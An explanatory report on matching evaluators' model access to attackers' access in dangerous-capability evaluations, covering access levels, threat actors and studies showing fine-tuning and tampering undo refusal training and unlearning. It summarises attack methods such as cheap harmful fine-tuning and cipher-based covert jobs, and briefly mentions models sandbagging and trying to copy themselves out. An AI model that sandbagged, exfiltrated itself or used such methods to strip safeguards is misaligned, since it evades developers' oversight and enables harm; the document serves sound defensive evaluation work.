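# Matching evaluator access to threat-actor access in AI capability evaluations

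## What does it mean to match an evaluator's access to an attacker's?

Companies that develop large AI models, and outside organisations working with them, test those models for capabilities that could help someone do severe harm, such as making a biological weapon or automating a cyberattack. Evaluators' access to the models varies widely. Some use the same interface as a paying customer, while others can inspect and alter the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up. Access also varies among the people who might misuse a model. Most can only open an account, but some can retrain the model on their own data through a paid service, and anyone who steals or downloads the weights can run and change the model without the developer's involvement. Evaluators therefore have to decide whether to test with the deepest access they can get or with the access a realistic attacker would have.

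Suppose an evaluator gives a new model 100 tasks in troubleshooting laboratory work, which stand in for the skills a person would need to produce a pathogen. The model solves 12 through the public interface. The developer then switches off the filters that screen the public product and lets the evaluator fine-tune the model freely, which means training it further on examples of the evaluator's choosing. The model now solves 61. Both scores are sound measurements of the same model, but which one better describes its risk depends on the attacker. The lower score seems the better guide for a stranger with an account, and the higher one for a thief who has a copy of the weights and knows how to fine-tune. The lower score could understate the risk from the stranger if they find a way around the company's protections.

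### What the two scores measure

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. Evaluations for severe harm nearly always use proxy tasks. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains that nobody can ethically find out whether an amateur with an AI model could build a biological weapon, but evaluators can check whether the model helps the amateur pass a multiple-choice test on how to synthesise a pathogen. They then compare the result with a capability threshold, a level at which access to the model would significantly increase someone's ability to cause severe harm, relative to existing tools.

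Scores on such tasks depend a good deal on how much effort the evaluator put into elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can through better prompts, tools, more computing time per answer or further training. The DeepMind paper cites work from 2024 in which Glazunov and Brand used tools, step-by-step reasoning and other techniques to raise performance on a cybersecurity benchmark, CyberSecEval 2, by up to 20 times. The models in that work are now old, but techniques like these need no privileged access, so two evaluators using the same interface can still get very different scores.

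Nine countries and the European Union published a best-practice guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It recommends that evaluators elicit capabilities to the level relevant to what they want to measure, which need not be the maximum. Google DeepMind's definition of the target is narrower and includes the attacker even before access is considered. It is the performance someone could reach with effort comparable to that of "a motivated bad actor".

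A capability is latent when the model has it but does not display it under the evaluator's test conditions. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes "dormant" capabilities, which are harmful abilities that developers have tried to train away but that return after a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round the model's training to refuse) or after fine-tuning on a small number of examples. Weak prompts, missing tools and sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, can also hide a capability.

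Fine-tuning can both bring out an ability a model already has and teach it a new one, so the line between the two is blurry. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* discusses how developers might delete a capability, and counts removal as complete when restoring the capability would take about as many resources as creating it in a model that never had it. By the same reasoning, a capability is latent to the extent that someone can bring it out with far fewer resources than that.

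*Safety Cases* (2024), a paper on how developers might argue that an AI system is safe, points out that one convincing demonstration is enough to show that a model has a dangerous capability. Showing that it lacks one is harder, because the capability might be latent and not appear in testing. The score of 61 is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do. An upper bound on what an attacker will achieve requires a further argument that the attacker could not do better than the evaluator did.

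The score of 12 has a different problem. It mixes the model's capability with the effect of its safeguards, which are the refusal training, filters, monitoring and account bans that limit what a user can get the model to do. Suppose that through the public interface the model refused 48 of the tasks and got 40 wrong. The wrong answers are evidence about capability, while the refusals are evidence about safeguards. Now suppose the evaluator turns the filters off and gives the same prompts to a helpful-only model, a version without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, and it solves 35. The rise from 12 to 35 comes from removing the safeguards, and the rise from 35 to 61 comes from fine-tuning.

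A refusal counts as a failure in a capability test, which measures what the model could do, and as a success in a safeguard test, which measures whether users can reach that capability. Evaluators therefore need to know which test they are running. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of leading AI developers, reports that company frameworks typically assess capabilities and safeguards in separate stages. At Google DeepMind, the capability test shows whether safeguards are necessary, and red teaming, in which testers attack the safeguards, shows whether they are sufficient. If a model lacks the capability, its developer can argue for release on that ground alone, but otherwise the argument depends entirely on the safeguards.

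*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists two versions of a model that a company might give its auditors: the production version with every protection, for observing real-world behaviour, and a version with minimal protections, so that refusals do not distort the capability scores. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to record whether safeguards were on or off and to justify the choice. Without that record, readers cannot tell whether a low score is due to the model's limited capabilities or to its safeguards.

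### Black, grey and white boxes

The usual terms for depth of access come from software testing. As Casper and colleagues define them, black-box access lets a person design inputs, send them to the system and analyse the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the system's inner workings, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, or some of its activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while processing an input). White-box access is full access to weights, activations and gradients (which show how a small change in a weight or an input would change the output), plus the ability to fine-tune the model.

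Each level of access allows techniques that the level below rules out. With black-box access, an evaluator can run test sets, write attacks by hand, or try attacks developed on another model. Probabilities can guide the search for inputs that make the model fail, and gradients make that search far more direct. An evaluator with access to the activations can alter the model's internal state instead of searching for a prompt that has the same effect.

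Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto white-box" access, in which the evaluator can run any white-box procedure through an interface but cannot copy the weights. It supports every technique on their list that full white-box access does, except copying. That restriction matters a great deal to a developer who fears theft but hardly affects the measurement. Casper and colleagues separately define "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, code, documentation and the results of internal tests.

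In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) sort the kinds of access a developer can grant into the same black-box, grey-box and white-box levels. They treat model access as one part of an evaluator's position, alongside information about the model and time to test it. Their black-box level includes querying the model before release, trying versions from earlier in training, reading the raw chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers), using a helpful-only model, and switching the input and output filters on or off. The grey-box level adds fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, seeing token probabilities and viewing some activations. At the white-box level, the evaluator can view and change all the internal states and fine-tune with a custom loss function, the formula that training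 tries to minimise. An evaluator who can only use the product after its release ranks below all three levels.

Access to a helpful-only model with its filters switched off thus counts as black-box access, which is reasonable because the evaluator still only sends inputs and reads outputs. But a customer and an evaluator can both have "black-box access" and face very different systems. In the invented case, the customer's system scores 12 and the evaluator's scores 35. The term describes how much of a model's internals someone can inspect or change, not which version of the model they are using or what protections surround it. It therefore needs a second label to show whether safeguards are on or off.

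Fine-tuning needs the same label. Charnock and colleagues list "unfiltered" fine-tuning, but a company that sells fine-tuning may reject risky datasets or mix examples of harmless behaviour into the customer's data.

Sources also disagree about where fine-tuning belongs. Casper and colleagues allow it only with white-box or de facto white-box access. Charnock and colleagues split it across levels, as described above. Brundage and colleagues put both custom fine-tuning and helpful-only models outside the box. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report from the British defence think tank RUSI, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) adopt Charnock's levels but move the raw chain of thought up to grey-box. They add that levels of access remain "non-standardised", as the table shows. A dash marks an item the source does not classify.

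| Kind of access | Casper and colleagues | Charnock and colleagues | Brundage and colleagues | Hurel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | – | black-box | outside-the-box | – |
| Raw chain of thought | – | black-box | grey-box | grey-box |
| Fine-tuning on one's own data | white-box | grey-box | outside-the-box | grey-box |
| Full access to activations | white-box | white-box | white-box | white-box |

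Fine-tuning through an interface can reasonably be called white-box access because it changes the weights, or grey-box access because the person doing it never sees them. From here on, fine-tuning on one's own data through an interface counts as grey-box access. White-box access means full access to activations and gradients and the freedom to modify the model, whether or not the evaluator has a copy of the weights. Access to a helpful-only model through an ordinary interface counts as black-box access with refusal training removed, whether the filters around the model are on or off.

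### Two policies

Matched access is the policy of testing a model with the access that the relevant threat actor would have. A threat actor is a person or group who might use the model to cause harm. The aim is to estimate how much that actor would gain from the model in the form available to them. Matching can require deep access. For an attacker who holds the weights, it means white-box access with every safeguard off. Charnock and colleagues use the same logic when they remark that fine-tuning access helps evaluators most if downstream users can also modify the model, either because the weights are public or because the developer sells fine-tuning.

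The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* extends the idea from access to effort. It advises calibrating elicitation to what relevant adversaries could realistically achieve, given their resources and alternatives. A sophisticated adversary might be able to remove the safety restrictions, while a less sophisticated one would mostly rely on common jailbreaks and easily found tools.

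Deepest access means testing with all the access that the developer and evaluator can arrange, whoever the threat actor is, so that as little as possible goes undiscovered. Casper and colleagues hold that white-box audits are more useful for finding problems, even in a system that its developer will only ever deploy as a black box. Charnock and colleagues expect deeper access to reduce false negatives, which are dangerous capabilities that exist but that a test fails to detect. Stephen Casper is an author of both papers and of the one by Brundage and colleagues, so the three papers' shared preference for depth does not come from independent groups.

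The two policies are equivalent for an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. They differ for a closed model that outsiders can reach only through an interface, and the choice between them then depends partly on how likely outsiders are to obtain the weights. A similar choice is how much effort to put into elicitation. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* considers the cautious option of using more effort than a threat actor would, calls it "likely too conservative", and leaves the right amount as an open question.

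### Access beside skill, money and time

An evaluator and an attacker with identical access may still get very different results, because access is only one of the things an attacker needs. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from a Washington think tank, describes the route to harm as a ladder. Every actor starts with some rungs in place, AI supplies others, and the rest are missing. The Frontier Model Forum advises organisations to list the tools, skills and resources an attack requires, and to distinguish actors by capability, from novices to advanced persistent threat groups, which are well-resourced hacking teams that often work for states.

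These differences can favour the evaluator or the attacker. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) observes that evaluators may have access to models without safety training and permission to fine-tune them for dangerous skills. Evaluators can probably outperform amateurs who lack resources and expertise, but they might fall short of a nation-state.

Evaluators often have less time with a model than attackers do. Charnock and colleagues note that two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They find that with three weeks or less, evaluators usually cannot design new methods, build custom tools or rerun failed tests. An attacker can keep trying for as long as the model remains available, and can also use what others learn in the meantime. According to the Frontier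 Model Forum, elicitation techniques often improve rapidly after a release, so a capability that nobody could elicit at launch may become accessible months later.

In the invented case, a thief who has the weights but no suitable training data or fine-tuning experience might get little more than 35 out of the model, while a well-funded team with the same weights and a year to work on them might get more than 61.

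## What access does each kind of threat actor have?

The five kinds of actor in the table cover most of the ways someone could misuse a model. The most common kind has an ordinary account on the model's API, the interface software uses to send the model requests. The entries for skill, compute and time are rough.

| Actor | What they can see and change | Safeguards that still apply | Monitoring and bans | Skill, compute and time |
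|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary API user | Inputs and outputs only (black-box) | All of them | The provider can watch the account and close it | Novice to professional team; the provider supplies the compute; any time while the product is on sale |
| Fine-tuning customer | Changes the weights through an interface without seeing them (grey-box) | Checks on the training data and the tuned model, plus any filters; refusal training may weaken | The provider can also reject the training job | Needs suitable examples or a way to score answers; each attempt can be cheap and take hours |
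| Insider | Depends on the job, up to white-box access and helpful-only models | Often fewer than customers face | The employer can log activity, restrict access and dismiss people | Often expert; the company's own hardware; months or years |
| Weight thief | White-box, with a copy of the weights | At most refusal training, which the thief can remove | None by the developer | Strong hacking skills; must find hardware; no deadline |
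| Open-weight user | White-box, with a copy of the weights | At most refusal training, which the user can remove | None by the developer, though a hosting company may act | The widest range of all; no deadline |

### The ordinary API user

An API user has black-box access with safeguards on. They choose the prompts, can connect the model to their own software, and can run it thousands of times. They cannot switch off the filters or the refusal training, so they look for inputs that get past them. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) point out that jailbreaks have kept succeeding on successive models as attacks and defences evolve, so a test of the safeguarded product gives only a lower bound on the harm an API user could do. In the invented case from the previous section, a user with a good jailbreak might raise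 the number of solved tasks from 12 towards the 35 that the helpful-only model solved.

The provider can monitor this user and close the account, but it does not always know who the user is. Many people reach a model through another company's app, and their requests all arrive under that company's account. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026), apps can now attach an anonymous identifier for each user to a request, so Google can trace a violation to one person and avoid acting against the whole project. This method depends on the app to supply the identifier and keep reliable records of its users.

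People with ordinary accounts can vary widely in skill. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, considers several types of user. One threshold concerns people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. A higher one concerns well-resourced teams, such as one with millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates of leading programmes. The highest includes teams backed by top-tier states. Any of these could open an account, so an evaluator who has chosen API access still has to decide whose effort to imitate.

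### The fine-tuning customer

A fine-tuning customer can change a model without receiving its weights. In the usual procedure, described in OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide, the customer uploads a file of at least ten prompts, each paired with the answer they want. OpenAI trains the model on these pairs, which can take minutes or hours. It keeps the weights on its servers and gives the customer an identifier for calling the new version.

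Some providers also sell reinforcement fine-tuning. The customer supplies prompts and a grader, which is a program or another model that scores answers, and training pushes the model towards answers that score well. Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* documentation recommends the method where labelled examples are scarce, so it could also help a malicious user who can recognise a good answer but cannot write one.

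OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all offer fine-tuning of closed models in late 2026, but OpenAI is phasing out its service. It closed the service to new organisations on 7 May 2026, and on 2 July it cut off organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new training jobs until 6 January 2027. The models on OpenAI's list for supervised fine-tuning are GPT-4.1 and its two smaller versions, all from April 2025. OpenAI will retire GPT-4.1 and customers' fine-tuned versions of it on 14 January 2027.

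Google, by contrast, is expanding access to fine-tuning. On 20 November 2026, Google Cloud made supervised fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash generally available, and its *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* describes a reinforcement-learning service too. Microsoft sells fine-tuning of OpenAI's models through its cloud. Any customer can apply reinforcement fine-tuning to o4-mini, a reasoning model from April 2025, but Microsoft offers it for GPT-5 by invitation only. Microsoft also extended training on the older GPT-4o for existing customers and expected to be the only provider of that service from April 2026. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning*, a 2025 paper on how providers might catch malicious customers, also lists Anthropic among the companies that have offered supervised fine-tuning.

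Providers tend to offer fine-tuning on older models than the ones available to ordinary users. Google, for example, opened fine-tuning for Gemini 3.8 Flash in the same month that it released three Gemini 4 models. Matched access for a new flagship model may therefore not include fine-tuning on the day of release. But a provider can add fine-tuning months later or offer it to invited customers, and an evaluation without it would then understate the access that real customers have.

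#### What providers check

Providers can check a customer's data before fine-tuning and the resulting model afterwards. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes both checks for the GPT-4 family. Microsoft screens the training file for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, and the job fails if the file contains too much of any of them. After training, an automated system holds simulated conversations with the new model and blocks its deployment if it produces harmful content too often. Customers cannot change the thresholds. None of the four categories is specific to biological weapons or cyberattacks, although the violence category might catch some of that material.

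Complaints on OpenAI's developer forum suggest that it runs similar checks. In a thread titled *Fine-tuning blocked*, customers say that OpenAI rejected training files they considered harmless without explaining why. In another, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a developer reports that a dataset that had previously passed began to fail, though no settings had changed. A reply says that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent a recurrence. These are anecdotes, but they show that strict screening can frustrate customers. This gives providers a reason to screen less strictly, so some harmful jobs will probably get through.

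Companies' practices have varied. When Bowen and colleagues surveyed the field in early 2025, Google's cloud platform let customers fine-tune Gemini 1.5, which is now several generations old, with no restrictions on the training data. Bowen and colleagues recommend that a company whose model has dangerous capabilities but reliably refuses harmful requests should develop "highly reliable safeguards" before offering fine-tuning, and should not offer white-box access.

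#### What fine-tuning does to safety training

A Stanford HAI policy brief (2024) summarises the best-known result, from 2023, in which Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two models on explicitly harmful examples. Ten examples were enough to override many of the safeguards in both models, and the training cost $0.20 through OpenAI's service. The models then complied with a broad range of harmful requests, including kinds absent from the training data. Training on 10 to 100 examples that were not explicitly harmful, and that content moderation did not flag, also overrode safeguards.

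The researchers concluded that the training had removed the guardrails over harmful behaviour the models already had, rather than teaching them new harmful behaviour. A customer with fine-tuning access may therefore be able to match the helpful-only model. In the invented case, a customer who trained away the refusals could reach roughly 35 without the developer's help, if the remaining filters did not stop them. Reaching 61 would take training data that teaches the task itself, which is much harder to find than ten examples of compliance.

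Providers have added checks since 2023, so the $0.20 figure is out of date, but work from 2025 suggests that the underlying problem remains. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) tested an AI agent that audits fine-tuning jobs, using attacks that basic dataset moderation does not detect. With its best set of tools, the agent caught 56.2% of malicious jobs while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless ones. It had some success even against covert attacks that use a cipher, which get past both data screening and safety tests on the finished model.

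The usefulness of such a detector depends on how rare malicious customers are. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 jobs are malicious. The agent would catch five or six of them and miss the other four or five. It would also flag about 100 harmless jobs, so someone would have to review nearly twenty false alarms for each real attack it caught. Attackers who are caught can try again under another name unless the provider can reliably identify them.

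Customers with no harmful intent also weaken safety training when they fine-tune a model, usually by accident. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) examined 150 checkpoints (saved versions) of fine-tuned models, made from two base models and two datasets. Fine-tuning lowered safety and made the safety measurements inconsistent. The study varied details that should not matter, such as the random seed used in training, and repeated the same measurements with the normal randomness in models' answers. If scores change for these reasons, a single test before deployment is weak evidence about the version a customer ends up with. A single score from an evaluator who fine-tunes a model once is weak evidence for the same reason.

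### The insider and the trusted customer

Insiders' access varies widely. A sales employee might have little more access than a customer, while a senior engineer may be able to read and alter the model's weights. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code that AI companies can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act, defines an insider as anyone with access to sensitive organisational resources who acts against the organisation. Its examples include senior managers, disgruntled employees and industrial spies who get hired. It also covers AI models that try to copy themselves out, and accidental leaks.

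Insiders may also be able to use versions of a model that no customer sees. Bowen and colleagues note that refusal training is often mixed in with other training, so an unrestricted version may not exist until the developer builds a helpful-only model for evaluation. Once that model exists, an insider could misuse it too. Bowen and colleagues consider this danger greatest at organisations that handle several versions of a model or keep unrestricted weights for research. A developer that gives evaluators deep access through a helpful-only model makes the evaluation informative, but also has to protect that model from misuse.

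Anthropic has the most demanding published position on insiders. It recommends that developers make a strong argument that their models would not significantly help even malicious employees "with maximal levels of access" cause catastrophic harm. The argument must account for internal tools with fewer restrictions than the public products, and for the possibility of unauthorised changes to a model. Anthropic expects this to require a usage policy for staff and some combination of compartmentalisation, controls and monitoring strong enough to stop employees from getting round it. The restrictions would apply to everyone, including the chief executive and the most privileged technical staff.

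This is a recommendation to the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following it alone. It applies only once models can fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as weapons development or AI itself. At its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic asks about people who use the products or steal the weights, and at the higher threshold it adds unauthorised access to models and unauthorised changes to them. It does not mention employees by name at either threshold, yet an employee with a helpful-only model could in principle get help with a weapon well before any model can replace a research team.

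Unauthorised modification also creates a risk that capability tests do not measure. An employee who can change a model may use it for their own ends or tamper with the version everyone else relies on. The European Commission's measures against insiders include checks of training data for signs of tampering and background checks on people who could reach unreleased weights. Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development work and have AI systems search them for worrying behaviour by people or models.

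Monitoring is the main constraint on an insider who faces no technical safeguards. Their employer knows who they are and can see what they do on company systems, so a long misuse project carries a high risk of discovery. But they can use the company's hardware, and they may know better than any outside evaluator how to get the most out of the model. Staff at cloud companies are harder to classify, because they may be able to access the machines that run a model without working for its developer or having permission to access the weights.

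Some customers have a similar privilege. Anthropic exempts certain trusted users, under access controls, from its classifiers, which are separate models that screen conversations for dangerous content. Google Cloud offers "cyber-permissive" variants of its Gemini 4 models to customers it has approved for defensive security work, on terms that include abuse monitoring. OpenAI is retiring GPT-5.5 Cyber Preview and directs that model's users to the most capable cyber model "available to you", which suggests that its customers also have different levels of access.

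A trusted customer has black-box access with some safeguards off. An evaluator who tests only the standard product, or only whether outsiders can jailbreak it, will miss what this customer can do. Vetting reduces the chance that the customer is malicious, but it protects less against a rogue employee of the customer or a criminal who steals its login.

### The weight thief

A thief who copies the weights avoids every safeguard that runs on the developer's servers, including filters, monitoring and account bans. Refusal training is part of the weights, so it remains if the thief took the public version, but someone who can fine-tune the model can remove it. A thief who takes a helpful-only version can skip this step. The developer cannot recall the copy or see what anyone does with it.

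Most discussion of who might carry out such a theft relies on a framework from *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), a report by the research organisation RAND. The report sorts attackers into five categories of "operational capacity", according to the people, money and infrastructure they can devote to one operation. It also defines five security levels, each of which should be enough to stop attackers in the matching category.

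| Security level | Attacker it should stop | People | Budget for the operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | 1 | up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional opportunists | 1 | up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | 10 | up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state-level hacking institutions, in standard operations | 100 | up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable of those institutions, in top-priority operations | 1,000 | up to $1 billion |

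The range is so wide because attackers have many ways to get in. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the original report, counts 38 distinct kinds of attack. The researchers estimated how feasible each would be for each category of attacker.

The EU's code includes a category of attacker that nearly matches RAND's third category, in the middle of this scale. The European Commission defines these "non-state external threats" as operations roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to EUR 1 million on one target. They already have major cyberattack infrastructure but no access to the organisation. RAND's category also includes insiders, whom the EU code treats separately. Companies that sign the code must name the threat actors that their security should stop. The list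 must include these outsiders, insiders and any other actors the company expects, so it covers state hackers only if the company expects them.

Anthropic also uses RAND's security levels in its recommendations. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, it recommends precautions against opportunistic theft. For models that could substitute for scarce experts in developing new ones, it recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", the fourth level.

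All these definitions describe the break-in and include very little about what the thief could do with the model afterwards, which an evaluator needs to know. Ten professional hackers may include nobody who can fine-tune a large model or who has worked with pathogens. The EUR 1 million covers the operation against the target, but not the hardware to run the model, training data or specialist staff. An evaluator cannot determine the right amount of elicitation from a security level, and has to make separate assumptions about the thief's skills in machine learning and in the field where harm could occur.

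The thief may take the techniques and design knowledge behind a model as well as its weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies the five levels to this knowledge and identifies 44 ways of attacking it. The knowledge is held in code, documents and people's heads, and someone could reveal some of it in one short conversation. A group with both the weights and this knowledge would come much closer to matching the developer's own test results.

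The capabilities of each category of attacker may change. Nevo warns in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI models will increasingly empower attackers with fewer resources. If so, a team of ten with good AI tools could carry out operations that once needed many more people, and a security level that was adequate against such a team would no longer be enough.

### The person who downloads an open model

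Someone who downloads an open-weight model legally gets the same technical access as a thief who steals a closed model's weights. Bowen and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers removed an open model's safety training by fine-tuning or bypassed it with jailbreaks. A user who lacks the skill to do this can download a copy that someone else has already altered.

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) observes in its report on open weights that developers cannot see how their models are used once people run them on their own machines. But NTIA notes that large or heavily used models are more likely than small ones to run in commercial data centres. For those models, the company that owns the hardware might notice abuse or respond to a legal request. Microsoft, for example, offers fine-tuning of open-weight models such as Llama 3.3 70B on its own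 platform. A person who uses such a hosted service is subject to some of the same oversight as a fine-tuning customer, but can avoid it by moving to private hardware.

People with access to an open model vary far more than any other group, because anyone can download the file, whereas ten professional hackers are at least a selected group. Evaluators can therefore easily specify what access to test for an open model, but not what level of skill to imitate.

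### Changing access, and needing the model less

Actors can move between rows of the table. An API user can become a fine-tuning customer by signing up for another service, or a trusted customer by passing a company's vetting, whether honestly or by deception. An employee who copies the weights becomes a thief, and if the thief publishes them, anyone else can become an open-weight user. An API user can also train a separate model on a closed model's answers, a technique known as distillation. Bowen and colleagues describe a less obvious route, in which people develop attacks on open models and then find that they also work on closed ones.

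Access can also shrink, as OpenAI's customers are finding, so an evaluator who matches access has to choose a time period as well as an actor. The access that API users have on release day may suit a decision that the company will revisit in three months, but it is a poor choice for one that is hard to reverse, because someone is likely to have gained a different kind of access by then.

The actors with the deepest access may also need the model least, which complicates any ranking of actors by access. A state that can put 1,000 people on a single theft can probably employ weapons scientists as well. It already has most of the rungs on the ladder that CSIS uses to describe the route to harm. Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons takes this into account. A model reaches the threshold when it lets a well-resourced team do work that would otherwise require recruiting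 one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. A team that already employs such a specialist gains less, however high the model scores with white-box access. An amateur with an ordinary account might gain more from a weaker, filtered version, because the amateur started with so little.

Actors with more access usually have more skill, but there are important exceptions. A criminal group that is good at hacking but knows little biology could steal a model's weights and still need the model's help with every later step. It could also sell the weights to a group that has a laboratory but no hackers. And when a developer releases the weights itself, anyone can immediately get white-box access, even without special skills.

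## How much more capability does deeper access reveal?

How much an evaluator gains from deeper access depends on what is keeping the model's score low. If filters are blocking its answers, or its developer has trained it to forget something, access that gets around the obstacle can raise the score a lot. If the test gives the model too little time or too few tools, an evaluator can fix that through an ordinary account. In the invented case, switching off safeguards raised the score from 12 to 35, and fine-tuning raised it to 61. Researchers have measured real gaps mostly on small open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can try every level of access on the same weights.

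### Eleven attacks on one model

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) made an unusually direct comparison between changing a model's prompt and changing the model itself. They trained copies of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model that Meta released in 2024, to forget hazardous biology. They then tried to bring the knowledge back with five input-space attacks, which change only the text the model receives, and six model tampering attacks, which change its weights or activations.

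The team tried eight methods of this kind of forgetting, which researchers call unlearning. Each method used 1,600 passages on hazardous biology to remove knowledge and up to 1,600 Wikipedia passages to preserve the model's other abilities. The team saved eight versions at evenly spaced points in each training run and added one model that other researchers had published, for a total of 65 models.

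The main measure was WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biology knowledge that has both peaceful and dangerous uses. The original model got 70% of the questions right, and guessing would get about 25%. A model that had forgotten everything would also fail this test, so the team measured general ability on three other benchmarks and combined the results:

unlearning score = (drop in biology score − drop in general ability) ÷ (original biology score − score from guessing)

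An unlearning score of 1 means that the model can only guess at the biology questions and has lost no general ability. The best method, representation rerouting, lowered the biology score from 0.70 to 0.26 and general ability by about 0.01. Its unlearning score is therefore (0.44 − 0.01) ÷ (0.70 − 0.25), or 0.96.

The table gives the biology scores, in per cent, for the best model from each method.

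| Unlearning method | Unlearning score | No attack | Best input-space attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.00 | 70 | 75 | 71 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.96 | 26 | 28 | 66 |
| Erasure of language memory | 0.95 | 24 | 38 | 71 |
| PullBack & proJect | 0.85 | 31 | 32 | 64 |
| Random misdirection | 0.84 | 26 | 34 | 57 |
| Representation noising | 0.78 | 29 | 30 | 65 |
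| Random misdirection with latent adversarial training | 0.73 | 32 | 39 | 64 |
| Gradient difference | 0.17 | 25 | 27 | 67 |
| Tamper attack resistance | 0.09 | 28 | 29 | 36 |

The last two methods damaged the model so badly that it often struggled to write fluently. For the other six, the best input-space attack added 1 to 14 points, while the best tampering attack added 31 to 47. An evaluator who used only input-space attacks would have concluded that most of these models had lost the knowledge.

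In the top row, which shows the original model with nothing suppressed, tampering added one point and input-space attacks added five. No tampered model in the table scored above 71, so tampering restored what the original model knew and added almost nothing to it. These results show how easily someone can recover a capability that a developer has trained away. They provide little evidence about gains like the hypothetical rise from 35 to 61, where fine-tuning improved a model that was already willing to answer.

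The two columns of attacks correspond only roughly to black-box and white-box access. Two of the five input-space attacks use gradients to find effective text, and a third uses the probabilities the model assigns to words. An ordinary API user cannot see gradients and often cannot see probabilities, so the input-space column may overstate what that user can achieve. The most effective tampering attacks were forms of fine-tuning, which a paying customer can attempt through an interface if the provider does not reject the data. Much of the gap in the table may therefore lie between black-box and grey-box access. Tampering also took less computation than the leading input-space attacks.

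#### What the attacks have in common

Che and colleagues also asked whether a model that resists one attack tends to resist others. They made a table of how much each attack increased each model's biology score, then applied principal component analysis, which looks for a few underlying patterns that can reproduce most of the variation in the data. The analysis gave more weight to models with higher unlearning scores, and three patterns accounted for 89% of the variation.

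Three patterns are enough, so at least some attacks exploit the same weaknesses. An evaluator who has already run several attacks may therefore learn little from another one like them. But the strongest pattern separated the two attacks that fine-tuned the model on biology papers from all the rest, so an evaluator cannot easily infer the results of those two from the others. The 89% figure probably makes resistance look simpler than it is in general, because all 65 models descend from the same original and the eight from each training run differ only in how long the training had lasted.

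#### Predicting attacks that nobody has tried

Evaluators of closed models cannot test jailbreaks that nobody has invented yet, so Che and colleagues used the five input-space attacks as stand-ins, since none of the unlearning training had involved them. Across the 65 models, those more vulnerable to the input-space attacks also tended to be more vulnerable to several kinds of tampering: altering the activations, deleting some of the weights, and fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text.

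Fine-tuning on biology papers was also useful because it gave a cautious estimate. For each model, the team compared the better of two such attacks with the best of the five input-space attacks. Fine-tuning did at least as well on 64 of the 65 models.

The team also ran a harder test, with private attacks from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models. Only the authors affiliated with the institute knew what these attacks were. The correlations with other kinds of tampering were weaker in this test. Fine-tuning matched or beat the private attacks on 60 of the 65 models, so an evaluator who treated the fine-tuning score as the worst case would have been wrong about the other five.

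Tampering results also modestly improved predictions of how well the most successful input-space attack would do. With four attacks as predictors, the correlation between predicted and actual success rose from 0.77 with input-space attacks alone to 0.83 with tampering attacks included. Stephen Casper co-wrote both this paper and the three that favour deep access, so the secret attacks are a useful check, and they produced the less favourable result.

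The team repeated the experiment with refusal, using nine published variants of the same Llama model. Eight were trained to refuse harmful requests, and one was a helpful-only model. Fine-tuning again tended to beat the input-space attacks, but nine models were too few to show a reliable correlation. This part of the study measured whether the models complied, so it tested safeguards more than capability.

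#### How quickly unlearning comes undone

Every fine-tuning attack used at most 16 training steps and 128 examples. Fine-tuning recovered more than 30 points on the biology test against every unlearning method that left the model useful. A single step on 64 examples added more than 25 points against six of the eight methods. One step of training cannot teach a model much biology, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

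Tamper attack resistance, a method designed to withstand fine-tuning, mostly did so. Only one of nine fine-tuning attacks raised the model's score by more than 10 points. But this was one of the two methods that left the model barely fluent, so it also removed most of the model's usefulness.

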